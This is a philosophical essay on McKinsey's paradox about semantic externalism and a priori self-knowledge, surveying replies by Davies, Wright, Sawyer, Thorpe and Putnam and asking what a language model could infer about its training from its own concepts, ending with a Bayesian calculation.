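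Wright thinks this version blocks too much. He imagines someone who rejects externalism and who, perhaps because of a brain injury, can't remember anyone in her community encountering water. She surveys other societies whose members have the concept, finds that all of them have encountered water, and concludes that hers probably has too. Her argument is good and could teach her something about her community. Yet it has the same premises and conclusion as Oscar's, and she too would be irrational to accept the premises and doubt the conclusion. So whether warrant passes depends on how the thinker knows that the concept requires water. Davies could restrict his principle to people who know this by reflecting on externalism, but he would then have to explain why that makes a difference.

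### An argument about the structure of thought

Davies noticed that other philosophical theories lead to similar trouble. The lecture *A principled solution to the problem of armchair knowledge* defines the general problem. It arises when a person has armchair warrants for the premises of an obviously valid argument, but it is implausible that she could settle from the armchair whether the conclusion is true. Besides the water argument, Davies's examples include one about the architecture of the mind, which runs roughly as follows:

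1. I think.
2. Anything that thinks has inner states that are structured like sentences.
3. So I have inner states that are structured like sentences.

The second premise is supported, in outline, by the following argument. Someone who has the concept *bachelor* and thinks that a man is a bachelor will infer that he is unmarried, whichever man she is thinking about. Davies argues that these inferences must have a common inner cause, and that this requires something like an inner word for *bachelor* that recurs in each thought. Whether brains contain such a thing looks like a question for cognitive science, so it would be surprising if someone could answer it just by noticing that she was thinking.

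A language model could make the same argument about its own network. The argument doesn't mention the model's training, so someone who rejected externalism would still have to explain what was wrong with the argument. Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity in far more detail than a living brain's. If they found nothing like inner sentences, anyone who still accepted the second premise would have to say that the model had never had a thought. Under Davies's revised principle, a model that accepts the second premise can't rationally take for granted that there is a thought for it to think and still doubt that it has the structure.

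### What a warrant depends on

Wright explains failures of transmission by what a person already needs in order to have warrant for the premise. Suppose you are at an airport and hear an agent speak the words of a final boarding call for Minneapolis. You conclude that she has told passengers in English that the flight is about to leave, which implies that she understands some English. But you could reasonably take the sounds as an announcement in English only because you already assumed that she understood the language.

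Wright calls this pattern *information dependence*. Some evidence supports a claim only for people who have certain background information, and the claim implies part of that information. The evidence therefore can't support that part by way of the claim. The agent's fluent speech might be evidence that she understands English, but it would support this directly, not through your conclusion about what she was telling the passengers.

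Oscar doesn't infer what he is thinking from evidence, so Wright has another pattern for knowledge that comes directly from perception, memory or introspection. It has four conditions, and Wright argues that the water argument meets them all:

1. If Oscar is thinking that water is wet, his community has encountered water. This is the dependence thesis.
2. Oscar can't tell from the inside whether he is thinking that water is wet or is on Dry Earth, where the word "water" expresses nothing and he only seems to be having a thought.
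3. If he were on Dry Earth, introspection would not be working reliably, because there would be no thought about water for him to know about.
4. If his community had never encountered water, he would be under this illusion.

Given the second condition, Oscar should claim without further support only that either he is thinking that water is wet or he is under an illusion of thinking something. To conclude from this that he is thinking that water is wet, he must already have some right to dismiss the illusion. By the fourth condition, he then already has some right to assume that his community has encountered water, so he can't acquire that right through the deduction.

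This diagnosis assumes Boghossian's conclusion that externalists must say people on Dry Earth have no concept corresponding to "water". If Korman is right that they do have one, Oscar can't know the dependence thesis a priori, and the argument already fails for that reason.

The anthropological survey doesn't meet the fourth condition. The woman conducting it regards the link between the concept and water as a well-supported generalisation. If she learned that her community had never encountered water, she would give up the generalisation and keep her belief that she has the concept. So her warrant for saying what she thinks doesn't presuppose anything about water, and her argument can give her a new reason to believe its conclusion.

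### Assumptions that need no evidence

On this account, Oscar might seem to need evidence that he isn't on Dry Earth before he can know what he is thinking. He would then have lost privileged access, as McKinsey said. Wright answers that Oscar has an *entitlement* to assume that his concepts are in order. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, Wright (2004) uses this term for rational warrant that doesn't consist in having evidence.

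People trust their eyesight without testing it first. To learn the result of a test, they would have to rely on their own or someone else's senses. Similarly, checking whether an apparent thought was a real one would require relying on other apparent thoughts. Since nobody can check everything at once, Wright thinks people may presume that their senses and concepts are working properly unless they have some reason to think otherwise. Oscar can therefore know what he is thinking without investigating his environment, and externalism shows only that there is one more way he could be wrong.

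Wright also noticed a flaw in the fourth condition. If Oscar's community had never encountered water, it might have been on Twin Earth instead of Dry Earth. His word "water" would then have expressed a concept of a different liquid, and his thinking would not have been an illusion. So Oscar needs to presuppose only that his community has encountered *some* watery liquid.

This changes Wright's verdict on the original argument. Given that presupposition, warrant does pass to the conclusion that Oscar's community has encountered water. But this adds only that the watery liquid is water, which Wright thinks Oscar can know a priori, much as he can know that he is here, wherever he is. Warrant doesn't pass to the further conclusion that his community has encountered a watery liquid at all, which is the conclusion that would be absurd to establish from an armchair. *Wright on McKinsey one more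 time* (2021) argues, against Brueckner, that Wright's solution depends on a failure of transmission in McKinsey's argument.

### Whether the conclusion is still a priori

McKinsey objects that his argument relied only on closure of apriority, the principle that whatever follows from something knowable a priori is also knowable a priori. In *Transmission of Warrant and Closure of Apriority*, McKinsey (2003) points out that this principle can hold where transmission fails. Suppose someone knows a priori that 7 is prime and 8 is even. She knows a priori that 7 is prime, but she can't learn it by deducing it from the conjunction, because she had to know it already to know the conjunction.

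McKinsey admits that failures of transmission make it harder to prove that closure of apriority always holds, but he can prove a restricted version that covers the cases Davies and Wright discuss. If a person's warrant for the premise depends on her already having warrant for the conclusion, any investigation she needed for the conclusion was also needed for the premise. So if she knows the premise without investigation, she must be able to know the conclusion that way too.

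Wright accepts this reasoning but distinguishes warrant that someone has earned, by finding evidence or a proof, from mere entitlement. It would be paradoxical if Oscar could earn a warrant for believing that his community had encountered a watery liquid just by reflecting on his thoughts, but it is less paradoxical that he is entitled to assume this from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* replies similarly on Wright's behalf that closure implies only that Oscar has some a priori warrant for the conclusion, while McKinsey needs to show that the deduction could give him a new one.

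McKinsey doubts that anyone has this kind of entitlement. Oscar has seen, drunk and washed in water every day of his life, so he has ample evidence that he has encountered it. If he had never had any such experience, or even indirect evidence of water, it would be odd to say he was still entitled to assume he had encountered it. McKinsey also thinks Wright's reasoning depends on a bad inference. When a wall looks red to Oscar, he may be entitled to assume, without evidence, that he isn't having an illusion. If it looks red and he isn't having an illusion, then he is seeing a red wall. But it doesn't follow that he may assume without evidence that he is seeing a red wall, since he learns this by looking.

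These criticisms are most effective against the claim that Oscar is entitled to assume that he has encountered water in particular. McKinsey concedes that people might be entitled to dismiss "wildly improbable sceptical hypotheses", though he knows of no form of externalism on which that would be enough. Wright's revised diagnosis comes close to an example, because Oscar has to dismiss only the hypothesis that his whole community has been hallucinating a liquid, which is about as improbable as any sceptical hypothesis.

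According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jessica Brown and Sarah Sawyer raise the related objection that it seemed absurd for Oscar to have *any* a priori warrant for a claim about his environment, whether or not he got it by deduction. Sawyer (2015), in *Contrastive Self-Knowledge and the McKinsey Paradox*, adds that if closure holds and Oscar knows the premises a priori, he also knows the conclusion a priori, even though he knew it before he began to reason. On this view, Davies and Wright have accepted the conclusion they were trying to avoid.

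Davies doesn't have to say whether Oscar has a priori warrant for the conclusion, because transmission fails as long as Oscar has to assume the conclusion. Mark Rowlands gives up the claim that Oscar knows a priori what he is thinking, and says Oscar knows a priori only that *if* the environmental condition holds, he is thinking that water is wet. Wright can't take either position, because he needs the conclusion to have an a priori warrant so that the first premise can have one.

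Wright also has to say whether Oscar knows a true assumption that he is entitled to make. If he does, he knows a priori that his community has encountered a watery liquid, as Sawyer says. If he doesn't, he knows what he is thinking and knows what follows from it, but doesn't know that this consequence is true. Closure would then hold for warrant but fail for knowledge. Silins (2005), in *Transmission Failure Failure*, argues that the standard view of transmission failure is inconsistent with the closure of knowledge. Wright would probably do better to say that Oscar knows the conclusion, but only in the undemanding way that people know they aren't looking at painted mules. He would then have to accept the conclusion, though this reading makes it less absurd.

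### Warrant that can't settle a doubt

Other critics think Davies and Wright have mistaken an argument's failure to persuade for a failure to transmit warrant. G. E. Moore held up his hands and inferred that there was an external world. This won't persuade a sceptic, because she already doubts that what she sees is a good reason to believe in hands. In *Transfer of Warrant, Begging the Question and Semantic Externalism*, Helen Beebee argues that failing to persuade the sceptic doesn't show that Moore's argument gives no warrant to people who don't share the sceptic's doubts. The water argument might likewise give Oscar some warrant for its conclusion, even if it wouldn't persuade someone who suspected she was on Dry Earth. Burge has also suggested that an argument can transmit a weaker kind of warrant than a proof provides.

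Mark Sainsbury makes a similar point about the zebras. If nobody has mentioned painted mules, a casual look at the animals gives you a warrant for believing that they are zebras and, by deduction, that they aren't painted mules. If someone seriously suggests that they are painted mules, a casual look no longer gives you a warrant even for believing that they are zebras. Neither situation gives you a warrant for the premise without also giving you one for the conclusion.

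Wright replies that raising a question about a conclusion can't always remove the warrant for the premises, because the argument may answer that very question. A detective who proves that a suspect was abroad doesn't lose her evidence when a colleague wonders whether he is guilty. Sainsbury would have to explain why the zebra case is different, and Wright thinks the explanation would be that you already need some warrant for the conclusion in that case. Sainsbury also leaves out the possibility that you ask the keeper whether the animals are painted, and then go on believing that they are zebras because of how they look. Your warrant for the premise would then survive the question without having answered it.

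The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Even if the water argument transmits a weak warrant, Oscar would need it only if he seriously wondered whether there was any water, and he would lose it as soon as he did. Davies can accept Beebee's point because he frames the problem as whether someone can *settle a question* from the armchair. It would be absurd if Oscar could resolve a real doubt about his surroundings by reflecting on his thoughts, and none of these critics has shown that he could.

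### Introspection without prior assumptions

Wright's diagnosis assumes that Oscar needs some warrant for dismissing Dry Earth before he can know what he is thinking. Jim Pryor rejects the corresponding assumption about perception. According to dogmatism, the view Wright (2007) discusses in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, seeing what looks like a zebra is enough to justify believing that it is one, as long as you have no reason for doubt. Conditions have to be normal, but you don't need prior warrant for believing that they are. Sawyer agrees, and concludes that neither the zebra example nor the water argument is a failure of transmission.

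If introspection works as Pryor thinks perception does, something else must be wrong with the water argument. Pryor examined the argument in a 2002 talk and in "What's Wrong with McKinsey-style Reasoning?" (2007). Larkin (2002) sets out the talk's version in *Comments on Pryor's "Externalism about Content and McKinsey-Style Reasoning"*. The first premise in that version is "I am thinking a thought with the content *water puts out fires*". With this wording, the premise is true only if there is such a content and the thinker has a thought with that content, so it would be false if she were under an illusion of thinking something.

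Wright shows that the puzzle can arise for words too, even if Oscar can know a priori, through introspection, only that he has a thought he would express with the word "water". Oscar understands the word, so he has the concept it expresses. If nobody can have that concept without encountering things it applies to, he can conclude that he has encountered some. To avoid this, one would have to deny that Oscar can know a priori even that he understands his own words. Rowlands's conditional premise avoids the difficulty, but it leaves Oscar unable to say what he is thinking without investigating.

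### Knowing one thing rather than another

Sawyer's own solution starts from the idea that to know something is always to know it *rather than* something else. At the zoo, you know that the animal is a zebra rather than an elephant or a giraffe, because you can tell zebras from those, but you don't know that it is a zebra rather than a painted mule. You would need this second piece of knowledge to conclude that it isn't a painted mule. People think the first is enough because they usually leave the "rather than" unsaid.

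On this view, Oscar knows a priori that he is thinking that water quenches thirst rather than that coffee does. He even knows that he is thinking about water rather than the liquid on Twin Earth. Anyone who understands the Twin Earth story knows that "Twin Earth" refers to a planet other than her own, so Oscar can be sure that he isn't there, just as he can be sure that he is here.

"Dry Earth" doesn't work like this, because Oscar can't rule out by perception or reflection that he lives on a planet without water. So he doesn't know a priori that he has the concept *water* rather than *dwater*, its counterpart on Dry Earth. He would need to know this to conclude that he is related to water rather than that his concept refers to nothing. The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow once all the contrasts are stated.

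Sawyer can say this without rejecting closure, because a person who did know that the animal was a zebra rather than a painted mule would also know that it wasn't a painted mule. She can also treat the zebra and water arguments the same way. But her solution is only as plausible as the theory of knowledge behind it, and it limits what Oscar knows about his own mind. McKinsey could say that Oscar doesn't have full privileged access if he can't rule out that his concept is empty. Sawyer could answer that people don't normally claim to know that they are thinking one thing rather than another they could never tell apart from it. This resembles Burge's view that knowing a thought doesn't require distinguishing it from every alternative, except that Sawyer makes the limit part of what the person knows.

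### When a model has reason to doubt its concepts

All these replies apply to step 3 of the model's argument. On Wright's view, the model can use the deduction to find out that its training was suitable only if it treats the link in step 2 as an empirical generalisation. It would then be in the same position as the woman who surveyed other societies. It could gain real support for a conclusion about its training, and the strength of that support would depend on the probabilities involved.

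Whether a model has Wright's entitlement depends on where such entitlements come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one version of the idea to the practice of taking people's word for what they think. Paul Snowdon objected that a convention about how to talk can't explain how people know their own minds. The objection is more pressing for language models, since there is no settled practice of taking their word for what they think. Wright's other reason for entitlement applies more easily to models. A model that did not rely on any of its concepts until it had checked them could not check anything, and neither could a person.

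The entitlement lapses if the thinker has a real reason for doubt. Oscar is unlikely ever to have a reason to suspect that he is on Dry Earth. But developers train models on documents about invented facts, as in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, and a model may know this. Suppose such a model has a concept of a rare mineral, and everything it can recall about the mineral has the same tone and covers the same few points. If it knows that these can be signs of synthetic documents, it has a reason to doubt that the mineral exists.

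The environmental condition determines what else the model should doubt. If having the concept only requires that other people had it, the model has no further reason for doubt, because whoever invented the mineral had the concept. If it requires that someone encountered the mineral, the model should also doubt that it has any such concept. It could express this doubt without using the suspect concept. Wright points out that a sceptic can refer to the word instead, and ask whether everything that someone seems to think with it is an illusion of content.

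The model couldn't settle this doubt by reasoning that it has the concept and so the mineral must exist, because the doubt is about whether it has the concept. It would need evidence, perhaps from geological databases that its developers didn't control. If it found the mineral there, it could again say what it was thinking about, but it would know this partly by investigation. On this demanding form of externalism, then, learning how developers train models can make a model lose some of its a priori knowledge of its own thoughts. Humans could in principle lose such knowledge in the same way, but they rarely have reason to suspect that someone has made up the things they think about.

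The doubt is much harder to extend to water. Knowing that developers sometimes use invented documents is not a reason to distrust every concept, just as knowing that some zoos might paint their mules is not a reason to distrust every zebra. Developers would have to invent far more to fake a liquid that turns up in recipes, shipping records, poems and chemistry papers than to fake a mineral. A model also could not reasonably suspect all of its training data at once, because it would have learned about synthetic documents either from that data or from a prompt that it could understand only by relying on concepts it acquired in training.

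## What would be known if the conclusion were accepted

Most philosophers who discuss McKinsey's argument try to avoid the conclusion that Oscar can know a priori that his environment has at some time contained water, because they assume he can't know this a priori. Thorpe (2022), in *Merely superficially contingent a priori knowledge and the McKinsey paradox*, points out that few of them explain what would be wrong with the conclusion. Thorpe claims that externalists could accept it without any problem for their view, because Oscar would know much less than he seems to, but doesn't claim that it is true.

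### Julius and the zip

A contingent truth is one that could have been false. People usually have to investigate the world to discover such truths, but Kripke argued that they can know some of them a priori. *Superficially and Deeply Contingent A Priori Truths* (Ruffino, 2016) explains one of Kripke's examples. In 1846 the astronomer Leverrier concluded that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and he named it "Neptune". He could know without any observation that if exactly one thing was disturbing Uranus, it was Neptune, because he had decided to use the name for whatever was disturbing it. But this truth is contingent, since something else might have disturbed Uranus instead.

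Gareth Evans gave a similar example in 1979. He stipulated that "Julius" would refer to whoever invented the zip. There may be no such person because, as Sainsbury notes, a committee might have invented it. But Evans could know a priori that if any one person invented the zip, Julius did. This conditional is contingent too, because the actual inventor might have gone to sea and someone else might have invented the zip.

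Evans called truths like this *superficially* contingent. They could have been false, but the way the name got its reference guarantees that they are true. Chalmers's *On the Deeply Contingent A Priori* puts the idea in terms of two-dimensional semantics, which Haukioja applied to Dry Earth. On this account, the sentence about Julius is false in some merely imagined situations, but it is true however the actual world turns out to be.

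A *deeply* contingent truth, such as that it is raining, has no such guarantee. Evans found the idea of knowing one a priori "intolerable", apparently because nobody could explain how a person would come to know it without using her senses. Thorpe adds that such knowledge would seem too good to be true, since learning about the world normally takes investigation. Neither objection applies to the truth about Julius, because Evans could explain how he knew it and he learned nothing from it about who the inventor was.

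Keith Donnellan objected that Leverrier knew only that his *sentence* was true, not the fact it stated. Suppose people on Neptune call their planet "Enutpen" and watch through a telescope as Leverrier invents his name for it. It would seem wrong for them to report that Leverrier knows that Enutpen disturbs Uranus. Evans could reply that a name like "Julius" keeps its descriptive meaning, so anyone who understands the name knows what the sentence states. Ruffino doubts that this strategy works and that the distinction between deep and superficial contingency is meaningful. If Donnellan is right and his point also applies to "water", Oscar would know even less than Thorpe supposes, because he would know only that his sentence "I am in a water environment" was true, not the fact it stated.

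### Why the knowledge would be of little use

By a "water environment", Thorpe means one that contains water or once did. McKinsey's argument, in the version Thorpe discusses, assumes that Oscar knows a priori that contact with water gave his concept *water* its content. If he does, he can tell from how the thought "I am in a water environment" got its content that the thought is true. Oscar's knowledge of externalism would provide the same guarantee that Evans provided for "Julius" by stipulation. So the conclusion would be only superficially contingent.

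Thorpe argues that such knowledge is *inferentially inert*, meaning that a person can deduce hardly anything interesting from it without empirical help. Suppose someone points at a stick and stipulates that "one metre*" is whatever length it has. She then knows, without measuring it, that the stick is one metre* long. She can deduce that it is twice as long as half of one metre*, but not that it is short, or that it is 150 centimetres long.

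She might try to make her knowledge more useful by also stipulating that one metre* is 150 centimetres. But her two stipulations could conflict, so one of them has to take precedence. If the stick's length takes precedence, she still has to measure the stick to find out whether it is 150 centimetres long. If the figure does, she is no longer guaranteed that the stick is one metre* long. Thorpe concludes that the guarantee and the useful information can't come from the same stipulation.

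Oscar would be in a similar position. He could know a priori that "water" refers to water, and that he has had a certain kind of causal contact with it. He could not deduce that his surroundings had ever contained anything wet or drinkable. His argument began with the thought that water is wet, but he knew a priori only that he was *thinking* this, not that it was true. Having the concept may require knowing something substantial about water, but Thorpe replies that this knowledge could be empirical and play only an enabling role.

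Nor could Oscar deduce that he isn't a brain in a vat. Suppose he has always been one, a computer produces all his experiences, and nothing else exists. To rule this out by reasoning that water exists, he would have to know a priori that "water" doesn't refer to something that *would* exist in such a world, such as electrical impulses or part of the computer's program. He can't know that without investigating, just as he can't know without investigating that water isn't XYZ.

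### Knowing that something external exists

In his 1992 reply to McKinsey, Brueckner distinguished a priori knowledge of "much detail concerning the character of the external world" from a priori knowledge only that something physical exists apart from oneself. The first may be unacceptable, but he thought the second was not obviously impossible. Kant and others have tried to prove that people could not have the thoughts and experiences they do unless there were an external world. Assuming that nobody could know a priori that an external world exists would mean rejecting every proof of this kind without examining it.

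Thorpe doubts that Oscar could get even this far. For all Oscar can know a priori, "water" refers to patterns in his own sensory experience, or to the kind of ideas that George Berkeley took physical objects to be. This objection is less convincing than the point about wetness, because the externalist premise that Oscar supposedly knows is that his concept depends on something outside him. If the concept could get its content from his own experiences alone, it is hard to see what would be externalist about the premise. So Oscar apparently could deduce that something besides himself had existed, whether or not it was physical.

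Thorpe's other examples don't have this consequence. What Evans knows about Julius is conditional. Thorpe also imagines someone who stipulates that "F" describes whatever total state the world is in, and who therefore knows that the world is F. But this would be true even if she were all that existed. So accepting McKinsey's conclusion, unlike accepting these examples, seems to require accepting an a priori proof that something exists outside the thinker. This is a real drawback, though Brueckner gives a reason to think it is acceptable.

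Jim Pryor has called it counterintuitive that people could tell what their environment is like by this kind of reasoning. Thorpe replies that Oscar would not know what his environment was *like*. Similarly, someone who says she is "here" says something true, but nobody would credit her with knowing where she is.

Noordhof makes the conclusion less strange in another way. On his view, Oscar's knowledge is specific, since it is about water and not just about something called "water", but the ability behind it is unspecific. If someone moved Oscar back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, slowly enough for his concepts to change, he would not notice that his thoughts had changed. He also couldn't distinguish his thoughts about water from those he would have had as a brain in a vat or the victim of a deceiving demon. He can recognise only that the preconditions for his thought hold, whatever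 they are. Noordhof thinks the conclusion seems absurd because people assume that specific knowledge must come from an equally specific ability.

Noordhof also questions what "a priori" means in the argument. Suppose that knowing something a priori requires grounds good enough for knowledge without any investigation. If Oscar still has to investigate whether the environmental condition holds, as everyone is supposed to agree, then he can't know a priori that his thought implies it. But knowing something a priori may require only *some* a priori grounds. Oscar could then have such grounds for thinking that the condition holds and still need to investigate, which doesn't seem absurd.

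### Concepts as photographs

Sawyer (1998), in *Privileged Access to the World*, defends accepting the conclusion. She compares acquiring a concept to taking a photograph. In both cases the world leaves a mark, and someone can later infer from it what must have produced it. Externalists deny that a mind that had never been in contact with the world could have these concepts, so they avoid the alarming result that people could learn about the world by looking inside such a mind.

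On Sawyer's view, a concept can't be faked the way a photograph can, because without the right causal history it would not be that concept. But a photograph can provide more detail. It might show that Ralph once went digging for gold, while having the concept *gold* shows only that there was gold or a community that thought about it. The conclusion also concerns the past. If someone abducted Susan and left her on Twin Earth, she would keep her old concepts for a while, and would be wrong to conclude from them that there was water around her now.

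Sawyer adds that people could learn in this way only what they could already have learned by ordinary means. She compares it to memory, which lets someone sitting and thinking recall that the battle of Hastings took place in 1066. The comparison makes the conclusion less mysterious but also less clearly a priori, since a fact learned from a history book doesn't become a priori when someone recalls it. Noordhof objects to the idea that empirical knowledge could become a priori merely because someone needed it to acquire a concept. Sawyer calls the knowledge "non-empirical" rather than "a priori", but the comparison with memory raises the same difficulty.

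By 2015, Sawyer had changed her mind and offered the contrastive solution instead. One of her worries was that the conclusion seemed to refute scepticism about the external world too quickly. In 1998 she had thought the conclusion ruled out having recently been a brain in a vat. If Thorpe is right that the knowledge is inert, it doesn't rule this out, and externalists have less reason to avoid the conclusion.

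### Putnam's proof

Putnam did think people could show that they were not brains in vats, but by a different argument. In his version of the story, the brain has been in the vat for its whole existence, and the machinery that stimulates it came about by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* gives a simple reconstruction of his proof:

1. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
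2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. So I am not a brain in a vat.

The first premise comes from externalism. A brain that had never had contact with brains, or with anything it could use to define them, could not refer to brains. Putnam suggested that its words might refer to features of the computer program instead. The second premise seems trivial, since anyone who wonders whether she is a brain in a vat is thinking about brains.

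This argument resembles McKinsey's, but its conclusion only rules out one account of the thinker's situation, without identifying anything in her environment. It also avoids the problem Thorpe raised about reasoning from the existence of water. Oscar doesn't have to find out what "water" refers to, because the proof uses a concept that he needs in order to understand the hypothesis.

Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, identify a further difference between Putnam's proof and McKinsey's argument. On Wright's diagnosis of the water argument, someone who suspects she is on Dry Earth has to doubt whether "water" expresses any concept. But if a brain in a vat would have thoughts, only different ones, someone who suspects she is one has no reason to doubt that her words express concepts, and she can still take it for granted that her word "brain" refers to brains. Thorpe and Wright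 therefore regard the charge that Putnam's proof begs the question as "not proven". They think the proof would have the same defect as McKinsey's argument if a brain in a vat could have no thoughts at all.

A brain in a vat could go through the same three sentences, which may suggest that Oscar can't tell what he has proved. Thorpe and Wright answer that the brain would be making a different argument with a different conclusion. Oscar can't coherently worry that he is in its position, because the worry requires the concept of a brain in a vat, which the brain lacks. Thomas Nagel replied that he could express his doubt more generally, by saying that perhaps he lacked the concepts needed to think the truth about what he was. Putnam's proof doesn't obviously exclude this possibility, though some externalists doubt that it makes sense.

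The proof also fails if scientists put Oscar's brain in a vat only last night, because he would still have the concepts he acquired before. Thorpe and Wright suggest that he could rule this out using what he learned earlier, for example that as of last week nobody was close to keeping a brain alive in a vat. He could not use this reply if the scientists had put his brain in the vat years ago and had since given him false beliefs about technology.

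### "I was trained in a water environment"

Suppose a language model accepts the conclusion in its own case and knows a priori that it was trained in a water environment. A "water environment" here can be one that contained water or another suitable source of the concept, so that it includes the possibilities in step 2 of the model's argument. This supposes too much, because the model could not know a priori that it was trained. Reflection on its concepts could show at most that something had connected it to water in a suitable way, and it would need empirical knowledge of what it was to find out that this happened through training.

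The model could not deduce whether its data described a real or a simulated world. Suppose that, of the two models trained on matching texts, the second was trained on texts from a detailed simulation instead of Twin Earth, and that the simulation's inhabitants write about a simulated liquid. If the inhabitants can have concepts at all, an externalist could say that the second model's word "water" refers to that liquid. Both models could then truly say "I was trained in a water environment", and neither could tell from this which model it was.

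Putnam's proof might not help either. It works only if being in the situation would leave a thinker without the concepts needed to describe it. A simulated computer can carry out real computations, so the word "computer", as used by a simulation's inhabitants, may apply to real computers as well as simulated ones. If the same is true of their word "simulation", a model trained on their texts could have the concepts it needed to suspect the truth.

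A more realistic case is a model whose developers train it first on ordinary text and then on synthetic documents about invented events. Like Oscar on the morning after his operation, the model keeps the concepts it already had, so Putnam's proof doesn't apply. Oscar can dismiss the possibility of such an operation because nobody has the technology for it, but developers already train models on synthetic documents, so a model can't dismiss that possibility for the same reason.

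The conclusion is just as uninformative about other aspects of training:

- It doesn't identify the developer, because any number of companies could train a model on text about water.
- It doesn't provide a date. Susan's concepts would eventually change on Twin Earth, so hers tell her about the fairly recent past. A model's weights could sit unused on a disk for ten years and then support exactly the same deduction.
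- It doesn't reveal the model's purpose. Developers might have trained it to answer medical questions or to write advertisements, and its word "water" could refer to the same liquid either way.

Repeating the argument for thousands of other concepts would produce a long list of things that had existed, but the model could not work out how many different things were on the list. Thorpe and Wright imagine a chemist who knows that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen but not in what proportions. He calls H2O "acqua" and H2O2 "hydra". He can think about water, acqua and hydra, but he can't discover by reflection alone that water is acqua and not hydra. A model with the concepts he expresses by "water" and "acqua" would likewise be wrong to infer that its training environment had included two liquids.

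### Adding stored knowledge

A natural reply is that a trained model always has a lot of empirical knowledge, such as that people drink water and that it boils at 100°C, as well as what it knows a priori. It could combine this empirical knowledge with the conclusion to deduce that its training environment had included something drinkable, or people who had the concept of something drinkable. Thorpe allows for such combinations and doesn't find it surprising that someone who adds empirical knowledge can draw interesting conclusions about her surroundings.

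We can test whether the a priori part contributes anything by leaving it out. A model that knows that people drink water, and that language models learn from what people write, already has good reason to think that its training data came from a world with a drinkable liquid. It doesn't need to reflect on what having the concept *water* requires.

A model's stored knowledge cannot help it determine whether its training world was simulated. The model trained on the simulated inhabitants' texts would have beliefs expressed in the same words, and many of them would be true of its simulated world. A model that used its stored beliefs to show that the world they came from was real would be arguing in a circle.

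The reply works best when the model learns something new about a concept it already has. Suppose a user tells a model that geologists discovered and named a certain mineral in March 2025. If the model can already describe the mineral's colour and crystal structure, which the user hasn't mentioned, it can reasonably conclude that its training data included material from after that date. This conclusion is useful, and the evidence for it depends on the model already having the concept.

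But the inference is empirical. It relies on a date supplied by the user and on the assumption that nobody had the concept before the discovery, which Burge's example of the theorising chemists shows could be false. It also doesn't depend on externalism, since an internalist would agree that a model that can describe a newly discovered mineral has probably learned about it from someone. The user could draw the same conclusion by asking the model to describe the mineral. For both the user and the model, the strength of the inference depends on how likely a model trained before March 2025 would be to give the same description.

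## How much a model's own states can tell it about its training: a probability calculation

If a model correctly describes a new mineral, the *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly that description supports the claim that some of its training data came from after March 2025. The ratio is the probability that the model would describe the mineral correctly if some of its data came from after that date, divided by the probability that it would do so if none did. A ratio of 50 would strongly favour the later data, while a ratio of 1 would favour neither possibility, because the description would be equally likely either way.

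Bayes' rule combines this comparison with each possibility's *prior* probability, which is how probable it was beforehand. We multiply each prior by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, then scale the products to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* probabilities.

In an example from *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, a table is equally likely to be red or white, and the light on it is twice as likely to be white as red. The table looks red to you. If a red table looks red in either light, but a white one looks red only in red light, you can rule out a white table in white light, which had a probability of 1/3. The other possibilities had 2/3 between them, so each becomes one and a half times as probable. The probability that the table is red rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probability that it is white and in red light rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

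### Thinking about water

Let W be the claim "I am thinking that water is wet". If W entails E, every possible situation in which W is true is one in which E is true, so W can't be more probable than E:

P(W) ≤ P(E)

A model that is 99% confident of W must therefore be at least 99% confident that its training environment met the condition. If it is unsure whether W requires E, this minimum is lower. A model that is 99% confident of W and 80% confident that if W is true then so is E must be at least 79% confident of E (0.99 + 0.80 − 1).

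This limit determines which levels of confidence are consistent, but not where confidence in E should come from. Moretti points out in *In defence of dogmatism* that learning a claim with certainty makes everything it entails certain too. If a model that was 60% confident of E learned W with certainty, it should become certain of E. The question is whether the model can learn W by introspection, or only something weaker.

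A weaker candidate is N, "I have a thought I express with the word 'water'". Suppose that a model knows it was trained on texts from either Earth or Dry Earth, that the texts match, and that the resulting weights would be the same. It gives Earth a probability of 60%, which is far too low but makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose also that, wherever its texts came from, it has a 10% chance of having such a thought at any moment, and that the thought is always the one it would express as "water is wet".

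| Claim | Before learning N | After learning N |
|---|---|---|
| E: the texts came from Earth | 60% | 60% |
| The texts came from Dry Earth | 40% | 40% |
| W: I am thinking that water is wet | 6% | 60% |

N is equally likely in both environments, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model learns nothing about which environment its texts came from. Learning that it is having the thought makes W ten times as probable, but the probability of W can't rise above 60%, because P(W | N) ≤ P(E | N) = P(E). The model can therefore end up confident of W only if it was already confident of E.

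If Boghossian is right that "water" expresses nothing on Dry Earth, a model trained there would have no thought to report, and the neutral claim N would be false. We would then have to replace N with "I *seem* to have a thought I express with the word 'water'", but the calculation would be the same.

An externalist may object that the model on Earth learns W, since its thought is about water. But imagine 100 models with the same weights, 60 trained on texts from Earth and 40 on texts from Dry Earth. If all of them treated their thoughts as proof that water had existed, 40 would be wrong. The externalist can reply that those 40 never had the thought W, so their error doesn't show that the other 60 lacked knowledge. That may be right, but it doesn't help any of the models find out which group it is in.

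### The same problem for perception

*Problems for Dogmatism* (White 2006) uses a similar calculation against Pryor's dogmatism about perception. In one example, someone puts you to sleep, picks one of three cards at random and follows its instructions. The instructions are to replace your hands with fakes, to leave them alone, or to remove them and leave stumps. You wake up and see what look like hands. The probability that they are real rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but the probability that you *don't* have fake hands falls from 2/3 to 1/2. So after looking, you can't be more confident that your hands are real than you were beforehand that you didn't have fake ones.

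Smith gives a general proof in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*. Let A be the claim that you appear to have a mole on your left thigh, and B the claim that you are a brain in a vat. Then P(B and A | A) = P(B and A) / P(A), which is greater than P(B and A) if A was possible but not certain and B and A could both be true. Learning A therefore raises the probability that you are a brain in a vat and appear to have the mole.

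One attempt to avoid this result replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, in which the probabilities of a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1, so evidence can raise both. Smith answers that you would also have to doubt that there is any fact about whether you are a brain in a vat with this appearance, and it is hard to see why you should.

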